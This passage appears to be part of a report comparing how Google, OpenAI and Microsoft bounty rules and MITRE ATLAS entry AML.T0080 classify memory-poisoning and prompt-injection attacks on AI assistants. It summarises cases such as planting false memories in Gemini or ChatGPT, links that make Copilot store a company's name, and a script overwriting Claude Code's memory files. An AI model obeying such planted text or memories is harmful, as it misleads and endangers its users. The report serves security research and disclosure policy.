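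Planting a false entry in Gemini's saved information seems to qualify too. The size of the reward is less certain because the attack could fit either of two categories. Particle News reports a maximum of $5,000 for manipulating context and a base reward of up to $20,000 for "rogue actions", the category that includes the smart lock. Google also combined its reviews of abuse and security reports and said it would pay whichever reward was higher. A researcher whose report is labelled "abuse" would therefore lose less than Rehberger did.

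### OpenAI's safety bounty

In March 2026, OpenAI made a similar change by announcing a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Its safety and security teams can pass reports between the two programmes. The older security programme remains the larger. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that it had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since 2023.

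OpenAI's new programme covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme also covers connectors, the Atlas browser and other ChatGPT tools, and pays up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems when the report includes clear recommendations.

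Rehberger's May 2024 report might do better under these rules, depending on which version of his browsing attack he submitted. The early version was too unreliable to pass the 50% test, but the improved one worked almost every time and would pass. He would also have to show harm. Planting a memory that the user likes ice cream probably wouldn't be enough, but deleting every memory or planting a false medical fact might be.

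A threshold is useful because language models behave unpredictably, and a company can't investigate every strange answer someone has seen once. But 50% is high for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat. An email that works on one recipient in ten would harm about a hundred people if a thousand opened it with a vulnerable assistant, and it would still fall below the threshold.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to an attack with several steps. In *Hidden in Memory*, for instance, GPT-5.5 stored most of the false rules for actions but did not always follow them later. Many such attacks would qualify if OpenAI counts the memory write as the harmful action, but fewer would if it counts only the later effect.

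### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes criteria for rating flaws in its AI products. In the November 2024 version, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to click, the rating is Important. An injection that only influences what the model writes is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles.

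Microsoft's criteria for prompt injection don't mention memory, so the rating depends on whether saving a memory counts as a privileged action. If it does, a link that makes Copilot store a company's name after one click would be rated Important. Otherwise, the link only influences output, and Microsoft's story about the misled finance chief would describe a content-related issue.

Microsoft's security researchers nevertheless presented such links as attacks in February 2026. A company can warn the public about a harmful practice without admitting a flaw in its product, so this isn't strictly a contradiction. The CoSnitch attack on Copilot doesn't settle the question either. Microsoft patched it about eight months after Varonis reported it, but it could steal data as well as write to memory.

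### What AML.T0080 changes

Microsoft labelled its finding with two entries from MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. AML.T0051 covers prompt injection, and *MITRE's AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines AML.T0080 as manipulating the context of an agent's language model to influence its responses or actions. AML.T0080 has two sub-techniques, "Memory", which covers getting the model to add instructions or preferences to its memory, and "Thread", which covers planting text in a conversation that the model will read again. The Einstein attack used both, since the condition stayed in the chat until the user's reply triggered the memory write.

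The ATLAS entry gives researchers and vendors a common name and number for attacks that they have variously called memory injection, memory poisoning and SpAIware. A company can use the number to connect its own alerts with published cases. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the entry, ATLAS places it under Persistence, the group of techniques for keeping a foothold in a system. This classification supports Rehberger's view that a planted memory is a security problem.

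*MITRE's ATLAS* (2026) catalogues what attackers do, including things that exploit no flaw, such as reading a company's technical blog to learn how it uses AI. An ATLAS entry therefore doesn't establish that any particular product has a vulnerability.

The catalogue also has no severity scores to help vendors judge how urgent a report is. Its entries list the kinds of system affected and a level of maturity (feasible, demonstrated or realized). PromptRiskDB gives AML.T0080 a "priority score" of 83, which appears to be the site's own addition. It lists the maturity as "demonstrated", although Microsoft has since applied that identifier to prompts that real companies used on the public.

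The definition also only partly fits some of the memory attacks. It lists two methods, and both involve prompting a language model. Cisco's script overwrote Claude Code's memory files directly, and LayerX said its web page forged a request to ChatGPT. These attacks match the definition's general description because they change the context that the model later reads, but they don't use either of the listed methods.

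Vendors do not have to follow ATLAS when they sort reports. OpenAI could accept that an attack is an example of AML.T0080 and still send the report to the safety programme, where the researcher would have to show that the attack works at least half the time.
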